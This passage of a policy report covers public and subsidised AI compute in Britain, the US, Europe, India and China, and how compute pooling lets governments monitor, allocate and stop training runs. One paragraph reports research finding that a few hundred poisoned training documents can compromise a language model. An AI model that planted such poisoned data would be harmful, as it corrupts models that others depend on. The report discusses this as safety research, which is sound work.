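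These percentages are not comparable with the 59% of Chinese capacity that the National Data Administration's platform monitored in summer 2026, because they measure the share of compute that researchers can apply to use rather than the share that officials can see. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 EFLOPS. The first monitors 600 but gives researchers none, and the second monitors none but gives researchers 10. The first country's share would be 60% and the second's 1%, but a university laboratory would be better off in the second.

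China's schedulable capacity, about 7% of its total at the end of 2025, is a somewhat closer match, but customers generally pay for machines they reach through a scheduling platform (subsidised commercial computing is a separate arrangement). The nearest Chinese equivalent would be the capacity that public centres give researchers free of charge, but there seems to be no national figure for it.

### Independent research, teaching and safety work

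The main argument for research pools is that they allow work that companies would not do or would not publish. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, trains language models for Welsh, Cornish, Irish and Scottish Gaelic, which commercial developers have little reason to prioritise. It has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would have cost over $1.5 million, far more than most university groups could pay.

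McIntosh-Smith went further and said that Britain could not train a large language model before Isambard-AI. This fairly describes the position of most academics, but a British company with enough money could have rented the chips.

Researchers are only partly independent when companies supply the machines. NAIRR's matching committee includes the donors, so a company may see a proposal to study its own products. As a sensible safeguard, NSF lets applicants who request only government-funded machines ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners. But a researcher who wants to test a commercial model usually needs its developer's cooperation. OpenAI has offered up to $1 million in credit for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. This is useful, but the company still controls access to its models.

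Safety research on how models learn suits a public pool better, because researchers have to train the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. They found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than they had expected. In a second project, the institute found that the way training texts depict AI influences how a model later behaves. Researchers can study both questions without the world's largest model, but they need control of the training data, which paying customers of a finished model don't have.

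Teaching needs even less compute. In an example from Michael and colleagues, a class of 150 students, each using a GPU for 10 hours a week for two weeks, needs 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running continuously for about four months. About NAIRR's reach, NSF's partner page gives a figure of 6,000 students so far. For teaching, a pool of modest machines can reach many people cheaply.

### Too small for frontier models

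None of these pools comes close to the computing capacity of the leading AI companies. Together, the four have about 46,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 4% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and they divide it among thousands of users. A British Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours over three months equals fewer than five chips running continuously. The largest award in the 2026 open call, used over six months, equals about 320.

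The pools could still train models that were near the frontier two years ago. Prabhakar and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to pretrain its V3 model, released in December 2024. All of Isambard-AI could supply that many hours in about three weeks, and the largest award in the open call would cover half of those hours. This comparison leaves out failed experiments and later training, which can take a lot of computing, and assumes that a university team could use the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

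Governments are trying to get around the problem by concentrating time on a few projects. EuroHPC is offering the winner of a competition up to 2.5% of its capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Counting only the four largest machines, that is just over 900 H100-equivalents, or about 8 million GPU-hours. Britain's Sovereign AI fund gives the companies it selects up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Awards of this size make serious model development possible, but each takes time from dozens of smaller projects. The European award provides far less compute than frontier developers now use, even though the competition asks for a model that outperforms the state of the art.

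### Old machines and slow decisions

Public machines' share of world compute falls quickly because governments buy them rarely and in large batches. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) confirmed that Isambard-AI and Dawn had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at their launch in July 2025. If world compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, it roughly doubled in those nine months, so the pool's share fell by about half.

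Britain's plan to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 may not reverse this. Twentyfold growth over the five years from 2025 is about 1.8-fold a year, well below the recent growth rate of world compute. If world compute kept growing that fast, Britain could meet its target and still end up with about a sixth of its original share. World growth may slow before then, in which case Britain's share would be larger.

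NAIRR's January list included 472 V100s, a model that Nvidia introduced in 2017. These older chips are poor for training large models but good enough for many student projects and small experiments. The main drawback of keeping them is that they take up electricity and staff time that newer chips would use more productively.

Cloud credit is a possible remedy, because users can move to new chips as soon as a provider offers them. Britain is testing this with a pilot for about 20 small firms, each eligible for up to £400,000. At an assumed £2.50 per GPU-hour, the full amount would buy 160,000 hours, slightly more than the limit on the mid-sized British route. The *Cloud access call* (2026) was open for only one week and allowed for a ballot if too many firms applied. Credit also leaves no publicly owned machine once it is spent.

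Waiting times vary more than the usual complaint about slow public allocation suggests:

| Route | Award | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | Small trial, 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| NAIRR Start-Up | One resource, up to 3 months | Review within 2 weeks |
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours, 3 months | About 1 month |
| AIRR open access | Up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, 6 or 12 months | At least 5 weeks after closing date |
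| EuroHPC AI for Science | 6 months | Up to 1 month after cut-off date |
| NAIRR research | Up to 12 months | Up to 3 months, plus 1–3 weeks of set-up |

The two-day figure is from Granted, a commercial grants listing, and the others are official targets rather than measured averages. EuroHPC's science route has cut-off dates about two months apart, so an applicant who just misses one could wait three months. That is short compared with the wait for most research grants, but long in a field where a competing team may publish first. The wait is seldom a serious problem for a trial or a course. It matters more for a start-up, which may do better to pay for a commercial cloud than wait for free computing time it might not get.

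## Subsidised computing markets in India and China

India and China mostly subsidise purchases of computing time rather than giving it away. Customers choose from commercial suppliers on a public platform and pay part of the bill, while the government pays the rest. Such a market can grow quickly because the suppliers buy the chips, but it helps only customers who can afford their share.

### How India sets its prices

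The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year government programme with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, of which ₹45.6 billion is for computing, according to a breakdown the government gave Parliament. The mission's Compute Portal lists cloud companies that have qualified through tenders. NDTV reported that the 2024 tender required each company to offer at least 1,000 AI chips within six months of signing. Each chip had to perform at least 15 trillion operations per second. An H100 is 66 times as fast as that minimum in FP16 and more than four times as fast in FP32, so the number of chips on the portal is a poor measure of its capacity.

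Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip and size of server. According to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, the lowest bidder in a category qualifies first, and the others can join if they match that price. Most of the prices are low, but some are odd. In IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a price guide from March 2026, a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s costs ₹3,176 an hour, while one with eight 80-gigabyte A100s costs ₹1,087. Four H200s cost ₹1,020 an hour and eight cost ₹1,125. This is probably because few companies competed in the expensive categories. Customers therefore need to compare prices before they apply.

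Longer leases can be much cheaper. The Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists one AMD MI325X at ₹169.20 an hour on demand and ₹85.50 an hour on a twelve-month lease.

### What a start-up pays

The government pays 40% of the computing cost for eligible users, according to an answer given in March 2025 to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Suppose a start-up rents a server with eight H100s for 30 days, day and night:

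| | On demand | One-month lease |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the server per hour | ₹1,224 | ₹1,072.80 |
| Full bill for 720 hours | ₹881,280 | ₹772,416 |
| Government pays 40% | ₹352,512 | ₹308,966 |
| Start-up pays | ₹528,768 | ₹463,450 |
| Start-up's cost per GPU-hour | ₹91.80 | ₹80.46 |

The on-demand result agrees with the price a minister gave parliament in July 2025, which The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reports as ₹92 an hour for an H100. That is about $1 at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar. Ministers more often quote ₹65, an average over all the chips, including small ones that cannot train large models. At the same 40% subsidy, a new B200 costs ₹194 an hour.

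The start-up in the example needs 5,760 GPU-hours. Under the rules on IndiaAI's portal, requests below 5,000 are approved automatically and a committee decides on larger ones. Shortening the lease to 26 days would reduce the need to 4,992 hours and avoid the committee. Applicants must submit between the 1st and the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. A company that applies on 25 October gets a decision after 16 days, but one that is ready a day later has to wait until 10 December. Applicants lose their approval if they do not start within 30 days.

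Users also have to qualify. Researchers need a record of publications or citations, such as 150 citations in total. Start-ups need official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding, according to IndiaAI's eligibility page. These thresholds keep out applicants with no serious project, but a start-up that only just meets the revenue threshold could run only about six H100s for a year if it spent all its revenue on them at the subsidised price.

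### Offered, assigned and used

India's original target was 10,000 chips, but suppliers had offered 34,333 by May 2025 and 38,231 by March 2026, according to IANS (2026). These figures count chips that suppliers promised to provide. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reported that companies had installed only about 17,300 by mid-2025, and that two of the first ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not installed any. Both were still within their six-month deadline.

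The most detailed figures on take-up come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to suppliers. The Economic Times reported its contents, and veda.ng, a private website, reproduced them:

| Stage | Chips | Share of committed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by suppliers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Used | 7,418 | 22% |

The 38% is an allocation rate. The 22% is closer to real use but probably still higher than chip utilisation. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users occupied a fifth of the chips, though this figure may come from the same letter. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a critique by an Indian think tank, put the number of chips "in use" at 15,114 in February, which probably includes all assigned chips.

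The latest official figure is 9.32 million subsidised GPU-hours, which the government had approved for 237 projects by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips could supply that many hours in about ten days, and the 7,418 in use could do so in less than two months, so the total cannot cover everyone on the portal. It probably leaves out at least some of the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt.

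A senior official said in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in India, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). telecomlive blamed the low take-up on slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money, while Takshashila emphasised the approval process.

The computing the mission offers may also not suit many start-ups. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) reports an estimate by Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, that more than 60% of start-ups asking for access want to run models rather than train them. A chatbot company needs machines every day for years, at a price it can build into its own contracts. Kate said founders wanted predictable access more than cheap computing, and complained of a seven-day cap on leases for fine-tuning. The official price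 list includes leases of up to a year, so the cap presumably applies only to some allocations. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that the mission was not yet running machines reliably enough for researchers to plan around them.

### Who gets India's subsidy

According to IANS, government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, start-ups and small firms had 76, and academics and students had 36. The money is distributed very differently, because a few model developers use far more computing than everyone else.

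The IndiaAI Mission offers a 100% subsidy for training foundation models and a 40% subsidy for running models and building applications, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. One company, Sarvam AI, had received 4,096 H100s and about ₹987 million in subsidies, about 88% of the roughly ₹1.12 billion the mission had paid out by then.

That was early in the programme, but model developers probably still receive most of the subsidy. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* page put the total allocated at ₹13.26 billion in May 2026. The 237 projects' GPU-hours would cost only ₹3.8 billion, even if the government paid the full cost at the highest price per card in the 2025 tender (₹405 an hour). Unless storage and other services were very expensive, at least 70% of the allocated subsidy went elsewhere, and model developers are the most likely recipients.

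Whether this concentration is a good use of the money depends on what the subsidy is for. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs on a few deserving organisations because scale matters so much for frontier models. Subbarao preferred tiers, with easy basic access for researchers working on safety and Indian languages, and more computing for start-ups that show results. The experience of research pools elsewhere supports Subbarao's view for small projects, which need few hours and little review. But a country cannot get its own large language model by giving a thousand applicants a few thousand GPU-hours each.

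The public gets something back from the large awards. Sarvam has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and the government was set to take a 1–2% stake in the company, linked to the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion. The subsidy was ₹987 million, or about $11 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, so the state could recover its money if the valuation holds. But developers keep the intellectual property, and Takshashila criticised the portal for not requiring users to share their models or data.

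### From paying for use to buying in advance

Under the 2024 tender, the government paid its share only for services that approved users had used. This avoided spending public money on idle chips, but left suppliers to bear the cost of low demand. If suppliers earned nothing on the 5,220 chips that were assigned but not used, they would have lost about ₹430 million of revenue a month at the average tender price of ₹115 an hour.

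The terms are becoming more favourable to suppliers. Officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell spare computing capacity abroad at commercial rates, which the industry had requested. In the latest tender, for 10,000 new chips, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning suppliers and allocate it as people apply. One official said this would help suppliers attract investors.

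When the government buys computing time in advance, it has to find users for the chips or pay for idle hours. Running 10,000 chips continuously for five years comes to 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹50 billion at the average price from earlier rounds. That is more than the mission's whole computing budget, so officials must expect lower prices, spread the payments beyond the present programme or buy less than full-time use. If users took up only 22% of the hours, each hour used would cost the government over ₹520.

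The case for a long purchase is reasonable. Suppliers can borrow more cheaply against guaranteed income, and model developers need commitments of several years, as Subbarao also argued. But suppliers with a guaranteed buyer have much less reason to look for users, and slow approvals would cost the state more. The mission has had trouble spending on time before. In 2024–25 it spent ₹192 million of a planned ₹1.73 billion, according to ThePrint.

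### Vouchers in Hohhot

Chinese cities often give customers vouchers that they can spend only on computing. Usually, a company agrees a price with an approved supplier and the city pays part of the bill, up to a limit. Customers have more choice than under a tender with fixed categories, but the city gives up the control over prices that India gets from its tenders.

Hohhot, for example, budgets 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers. Lian reported that the same fund includes 20 million yuan for vouchers that customers spend on AI models, but does not give the discount rate or the amount that companies have claimed.

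Even if companies claim all 50 million yuan, the vouchers would use little of the city's capacity, though they can matter a lot to individual start-ups. If a voucher covers half the bill and an H100-equivalent costs 10 yuan an hour, the programme would support 10 million hours a year, enough to keep about 1,140 H100-equivalents running. That is less than 1% of Hohhot's 125,000 PFLOPS. If vouchers covered only a fifth of each bill, the share would still be only about 2%.

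Hohhot plans to expand to 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026, although Lian says it still has to improve in areas including utilisation and finding international customers. In May the regional data exchange opened a section there for trading model output by the token, but Lian considers the section's trading volume still unproven.

### Computing supermarkets and computing banks

The computing supermarket, the online shop on the China Computing Power Platform, had more than 10,000 registered companies and 2,000 products in September 2026, according to Xinhua. Registrations had grown about tenfold in 14 months, which shows interest. But a company can register and never buy anything, and a supplier can list one cluster as several products, for instance one sold by the hour and another by the month.

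The number of users on a platform is a poor measure of the computing it delivers. India's portal listed only 197 end users in June 2026, yet one company, Sarvam, had received over 4,000 H100s. A platform with 10,000 small customers could easily deliver less computing than India's. To allow a comparison, the Chinese platform would need to publish the card-hours it sold and the card-hours customers used, preferably with the number of paying customers.

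Computing banks are less developed. China Daily describes them, along with supermarkets, as service models that China is exploring. The name suggests that owners deposit spare capacity and withdraw computing later. Unlike money, chip time cannot be saved. If a company deposits 100 idle cards for a holiday week, the bank has to find someone to use the 16,800 card-hours that week. In return, the company gets a claim on other machines later. If many depositors want their hours back during the same busy month, the bank must buy capacity at high prices or make them wait. A computing bank therefore works best when its members are busy at different times.

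### The 2026 campaign for small firms

In 2026 MIIT launched a national campaign to make computing affordable for small and medium-sized firms. It is trying out models such as computing "supermarkets" and computing "banks". Xinhua reported that Zhong Zhihong, the ministry's chief engineer, listed lower costs and easier access among the next steps.

Shanghai's June call for computing partners, which cites the campaign as one of its grounds, is an example of how a city carries it out. Suppliers promise to serve users in Shanghai through the city's platforms, where users rent computing and models for projects they have described in advance. According to Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration, the city organises meetings between the two sides and may give money to partners that achieve results. Both suppliers and users can receive this support. All partners must be organisations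 established in Shanghai, which is understandable for a city spending its own budget but does little for a national market. If every city supported only local companies, a small firm in a poor province could get no discount on any of the thousands of products it saw on the national platform.

For firms with irregular demand, the way suppliers charge can matter as much as a discount. DataCanvas's price of 18 yuan per unit of computing consumed equals about 57 yuan, or $8.50, for an hour of an H100 at its full rated speed. The Indian tender price of ₹153 is about $1.70 an hour, but the customer pays it whether or not the chip is busy. Before the subsidy, an Indian customer who keeps the chip busy 20% of the time also pays about $8.50 for each hour of work. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the chip runs at full rated speed whenever it is busy.

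Fang Lei of DataCanvas told the China Securities Journal that students could learn to work with AI models on the company's platform for a few hundred yuan. Fang also described a large manufacturer that spent 6 million yuan on AI experiments in its first year and 30 million in its second. These are a seller's own success stories, but they suggest that some customers buy a little computing at first and much more once they find a use for it.

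Subsidies alone do not solve the problem of idle machines. Xia Lixue of Infinigence told the same newspaper that average utilisation at China's AI centres was below 60%, and estimates from CAICT and Tencent are much lower. A voucher is of little use to a company that would have to rewrite its software to run on the idle chips.

### How subsidies can be misused

There is little public evidence of fraud in either country, but each kind of subsidy is vulnerable in different ways. When a voucher covers a percentage of a freely agreed price, the supplier and customer can inflate the bill. For example, if a job is worth 100,000 yuan and the city pays half, the supplier can invoice 200,000 and secretly return 100,000 to the customer. The city then pays for the whole job and the customer pays nothing. Two companies with the same owner could also claim vouchers for computing that nobody needed.

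India's fixed tender prices make it harder to inflate invoices. The greater risk there is that users request more hours than they need, especially model developers who train for free, or resell subsidised hours to companies that do not qualify. IndiaAI requires regular audits and restricts access to approved internet addresses, which should make resale harder. Its users page has columns for each recipient's name, chips, supplier and subsidy. If IndiaAI added the hours each recipient used, outsiders could spot large awards that went mostly unused.

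## What pooling lets a government see and control

Large clusters of chips are much harder to hide than trained AI models, datasets or programs, which anyone who has them can copy in minutes. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 homes, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading one of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that governing AI through computing is practical because a government can detect large clusters, count their chips and withhold chips from people who break the rules, and because only a handful of companies make advanced chips.

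The paper describes three uses of this power. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, allocation means influencing who gets the compute to build it, and enforcement means making people follow the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do when they keep records, check customers' identities and block illicit payments. A pooled platform can add another intermediary above the cloud companies, with records from many owners in one place.

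Two developments since 2024 affect these arguments. President Trump revoked the American executive order that both papers discussed as a first step. Developers have become better at training one model across several sites, which Sastry and colleagues had warned would make large runs harder to identify. Google's experiments show that the technique works at a modest scale. Training across sites weakens any system that looks for one enormous data centre, but it makes pooled records more useful, because each centre's records cover only part of the run.

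### What each degree of pooling adds

| Degree | Visibility | Allocation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Who owns large clusters, and where | Which regions lack capacity | Whom to inspect |
| Monitoring | How heavily the machines are used, and sometimes by whom | Which machines are idle | Evidence of a breach |
| Open to scheduling | What customers request before a job starts | Power to put some jobs first | Power to refuse a job |
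| Outside use | Which jobs ran, where and for how long | Who actually got the machines | Power to stop a job, if the owner allows it |

Listing a cluster gives a government roughly the information that the revoked American order required. According to Heim and colleagues, companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that had fast internal links and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s in FP16, so even Huawei's Horinger campus, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, would have been below the threshold. The threshold for China's 2024 register was much lower, at about 200 H100s.

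Officials can tell from a list of clusters who could train a very large model, but they need readings from the machines to tell who is probably doing so.

### A large training run in the hourly readings

The American order used 10^26 operations as its threshold for reporting a training run. The time a run takes is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × rated speed of one chip × share of rated speed achieved)

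An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second in FP16. At 40% of rated speed, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and take about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days. Heim and colleagues gave an example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of rated speed, but by the same FP16 rating, about 38,000 would reach the threshold in that time at that speed.

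Suppose a company leases 10,000 H100-equivalents for this run from a centre that reports to Xiamen's city platform. The centre sends the customer's name, its leased capacity and 24 hourly readings a day, so the run would produce almost 7,000 sets of readings:

| Reading | During the run | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Leased capacity | About 10,000 PFLOPS every day for 290 days | The customer resells the capacity |
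| Chip load | High and nearly constant, day and night | A long queue of separate jobs |
| Chip memory | Nearly full throughout | A large finished model serving users |
| Network load | Steady | Inference, or moving stored data |

The size of the contract would also attract attention. The run needs about 70 million card-hours, which would cost roughly 700 million yuan at an assumed 10 yuan each.

Chip load is probably the most informative of the hourly readings. In the invented sample data in Xiamen's interface document, one customer's load rises from 48% at five in the morning to 95% at ten, then falls to 45% by midnight. A service that people use during the day might show this pattern, whereas a training run need not slow down at night. Separate figures for internal and outside network traffic would also help tell the two apart, because training mostly moves data between servers while a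 public chatbot constantly exchanges data with the internet. But Xiamen's form has only a single percentage for network use.

Load is a poor measure of the number of operations, however, because chips can appear 95% busy while achieving only 40% of their rated speed. An official who multiplied the rated speed by 95% would conclude that the run had passed 10^26 operations after about 120 days, when it needed 290. This error is acceptable in a warning system because it makes the warning early, but it would matter much more if the official used the figure to prove that a company had broken the law.

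Software can do some of the work of sorting jobs by type. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which a program used readings from AI chips to identify which of ten kinds of model a job used, with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of machine, so accuracy in commercial data centres would probably be lower. Even a program that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs are frontier training runs, and the program misclassifies 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag 9 or 10 of the real runs and about 50 other jobs. Officials would then have to investigate about six jobs for every frontier run they found.

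Pooling helps most when a developer splits a training run across centres. Suppose the company trains for 97 days at each of three centres, one after another. Each centre records about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. A platform that receives all three sets of records can add them up, because Xiamen's form identifies customers by their official registration number. Without a platform, the three centres would have to share customer data with one another to find the total. The company could still hide the total by leasing through subsidiaries with different registration numbers, unless officials also knew who owned them.

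### What the readings would miss

The readings do not identify the model, the data or the purpose of the run. Xiamen's contract form has a field for the "computing scenario", with 13 codes that include transport, manufacturing, finance, farming and the marine industry. None is for training a general-purpose model, so a training run of any size could be recorded under another code, such as "smart commerce". The form also has a description field, but the centre can fill it in vaguely.

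According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies cannot currently verify details such as the training data without seeing a customer's code or data. Confidential computing could solve this by using special hardware that lets a customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. A developer could, for instance, prove that it had run a required safety test. Chips such as the H100 already have the basic hardware, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this use in commercial data centres.

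Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than missing detail. The National Data Administration's platform monitored about 59% of China's AI capacity in summer 2026, and there is no public evidence that it receives customers' names. Xiamen's interface is for centres that rent out machines, but the largest technology companies can train models on machines they own. Heim and colleagues argue that internal use should face the same rules as rented computing, because a company could otherwise avoid the rules by not calling itself a customer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could also rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. A Chinese platform receives no readings from those machines unless their foreign owners agree to send them.

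Published national totals can't be used to find a run. The run in the example uses about 0.4% of China's July capacity, far less than the difference between the two agencies' counts.

### Deciding who gets the machines

Allocation is what existing pools do most openly. Sastry and colleagues cite the American research pool, NAIRR, as a leading example because its managers choose projects instead of selling computing time to the highest bidder. They suggest that governments could go further and give cheap computing to developers of protective technologies, such as cyberdefense tools, so that these arrive before the dangers they address.

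A scheduling platform could do this by reserving machines or moving chosen jobs to the front of the queue. The 110 EFLOPS that China's national platform could schedule at the end of 2025 would complete the 10^26 run in about 26 days at 40% of rated speed. But those machines are probably spread over many centres with different chips, so they are better suited to thousands of smaller projects.

This kind of steering requires officials to judge in advance which research is protective, and Sastry and colleagues warn that poorly supervised support can end up going to risky work. Many economists would rather give researchers money to spend on whatever they need most. Allocating compute directly makes more sense when chips are scarce, because a technology company can still outbid a university that has a grant.

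The government also cannot allocate machines it does not control. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

### Stopping a run

Cloud companies already cut off customers' accounts for unpaid bills and abuse. Heim and colleagues consider this a highly feasible way to enforce AI rules. Blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider usually cannot tell which model a customer is running.

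A platform could make a refusal apply at every centre that takes jobs through it. Suppose a regulator orders a centre to end the 10,000-chip run after 200 days. The developer probably has a saved copy of the half-trained model and could continue elsewhere. If the platform controlled access to most of the country's large clusters, continuing would be difficult. But when the platform can schedule only about 7% of national capacity, the developer can lease machines directly from another owner.

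The legal power to stop a run matters more than the technical power. Heim and colleagues say an enforcement system needs formal rules on when developers may use computing at a given scale, channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority. MIIT's construction plan for China's interconnection nodes provides a channel, since every node sends its monitoring data to the national node. It also divides the work between regulators and companies. But it has no rule about when a developer should lose access, so a regulator who spotted a worrying run would need authority from another law to stop it.

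Sastry and colleagues argue that companies should not make these decisions themselves, because they earn money from every customer they accept. They also discuss controls built into the hardware, such as limits on how many chips can be linked together or a requirement that several parties approve a large run. These controls would work without a pooled platform, but they need much more research.

### Reporting duties and customer checks

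Most of the relevant American rules now concern exports:

| Rule | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners report very large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed US customer-identification rule, 2024 | Cloud companies verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Apparently never made final |
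| EU AI Act | Developers document general-purpose models and assess the riskiest | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| US chip-export rule, January 2026 | Exporters of certain chips to China meet conditions that include customer checks | In force |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies above a threshold | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

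The revoked order had covered domestic and foreign developers. Prabhakar and colleagues found that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in August 2026, although states have many AI rules. The proposed customer-identification rule would have applied to all foreign customers of American cloud companies, no matter how little computing they used. Critics said it would harm privacy and competitiveness without doing much to stop cyberattacks.

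The European law puts the main duty on the developer. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach the European threshold in 29 days. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but no data centre has to confirm the developer's figures. Records from a pooled platform could be used to check those figures, though EuroHPC's machines are a small part of European capacity.

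In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, made it easier to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers these sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the exporter must certify that there are customer checks and safeguards on remote access, among other conditions. American policy therefore still requires customer identification as a condition of selling these chips to China.

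The November rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so the threshold in FP16 is 750 PFLOPS, or about 760 H100s.

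A cluster of 760 H100s is far smaller than a frontier developer needs. At 40% of rated speed, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The American rule thus reaches much smaller customers than the old reporting duty did, but whether it applies depends on who the customer is, regardless of what they compute.

The rule also affects pooling because it adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Ten Malaysian centres that each rent 100 H100s to Chinese companies would all be below the threshold if they operated separately. If a common scheduler moved jobs among them, they could count as one site with 1,000 H100s. A shared list of centres probably would not have this effect, because it doesn't move work between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the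 machines that serve Chinese customers.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the aim is closer scrutiny of data centres run by third parties. Licence applications could show the American government some of the computing that China's platforms miss, but only where a supplier has to apply and does so honestly.

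### Whether national totals could support an international agreement

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI would be harder to limit than nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count missiles but AI is digital. Sastry and colleagues answer that chips are also physical objects that can be counted. If countries agreed to limit their computing, published totals such as China's 2,450 EFLOPS for July 2026 would be an obvious starting point.

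However, they would be a poor basis for a limit on large training runs. If China left 10% of that total, or 245 EFLOPS, out of its declaration, the hidden chips could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days at 40% of rated speed. Enforcing such a limit would require detecting small omissions, and outside estimates are much too rough for that. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about four-fifths of the national total China declared for the end of 2025.

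An agreement would also have to define what counts toward a country's total. If only machines inside the country counted, a company could rent more computing abroad and stay within the national limit.

Declarations for individual sites would be easier to verify. Each country could list its largest data centres with their chips and power supply, and outsiders could compare the list with satellite images. Inspectors could then visit a few sites at random. These checks would work best for the biggest clusters, although Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres run ordinary servers and that a determined government could build underground.

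Their other proposal is an international registry that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. China's compute identifiers look like part of such a system, but a chip gets one only if its owner registers it. A registry that begins at the factory could reveal chips that a maker sold but no platform listed. Covering chips made in China would require Chinese factories to cooperate.

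Published totals could still be useful before any agreement exists. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles put pressure on American politicians to build more. An American official who believed that China had 33% of the world's computing power, as one Chinese index suggested, might react very differently from one who had seen estimates of 5–10% for AI chips. Consistent totals with clear definitions would make such mistakes less likely. They could also encourage a race if they showed that a rival was catching up.

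### Objections to central monitoring

Companies have good reasons to keep their computing records secret. A rival who knew how many chips a developer had used, and for how long, could estimate the cost of matching the resulting model. Sastry and colleagues add that staff who move from a regulator to a competitor could take such knowledge with them. They propose exempting small users and collecting as little as possible about the rest. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they suspect a violation. Xiamen, by contrast, collects details of every customer, however small. If the aim were to find large training runs, the city would lose very little useful information by exempting anyone who leased fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

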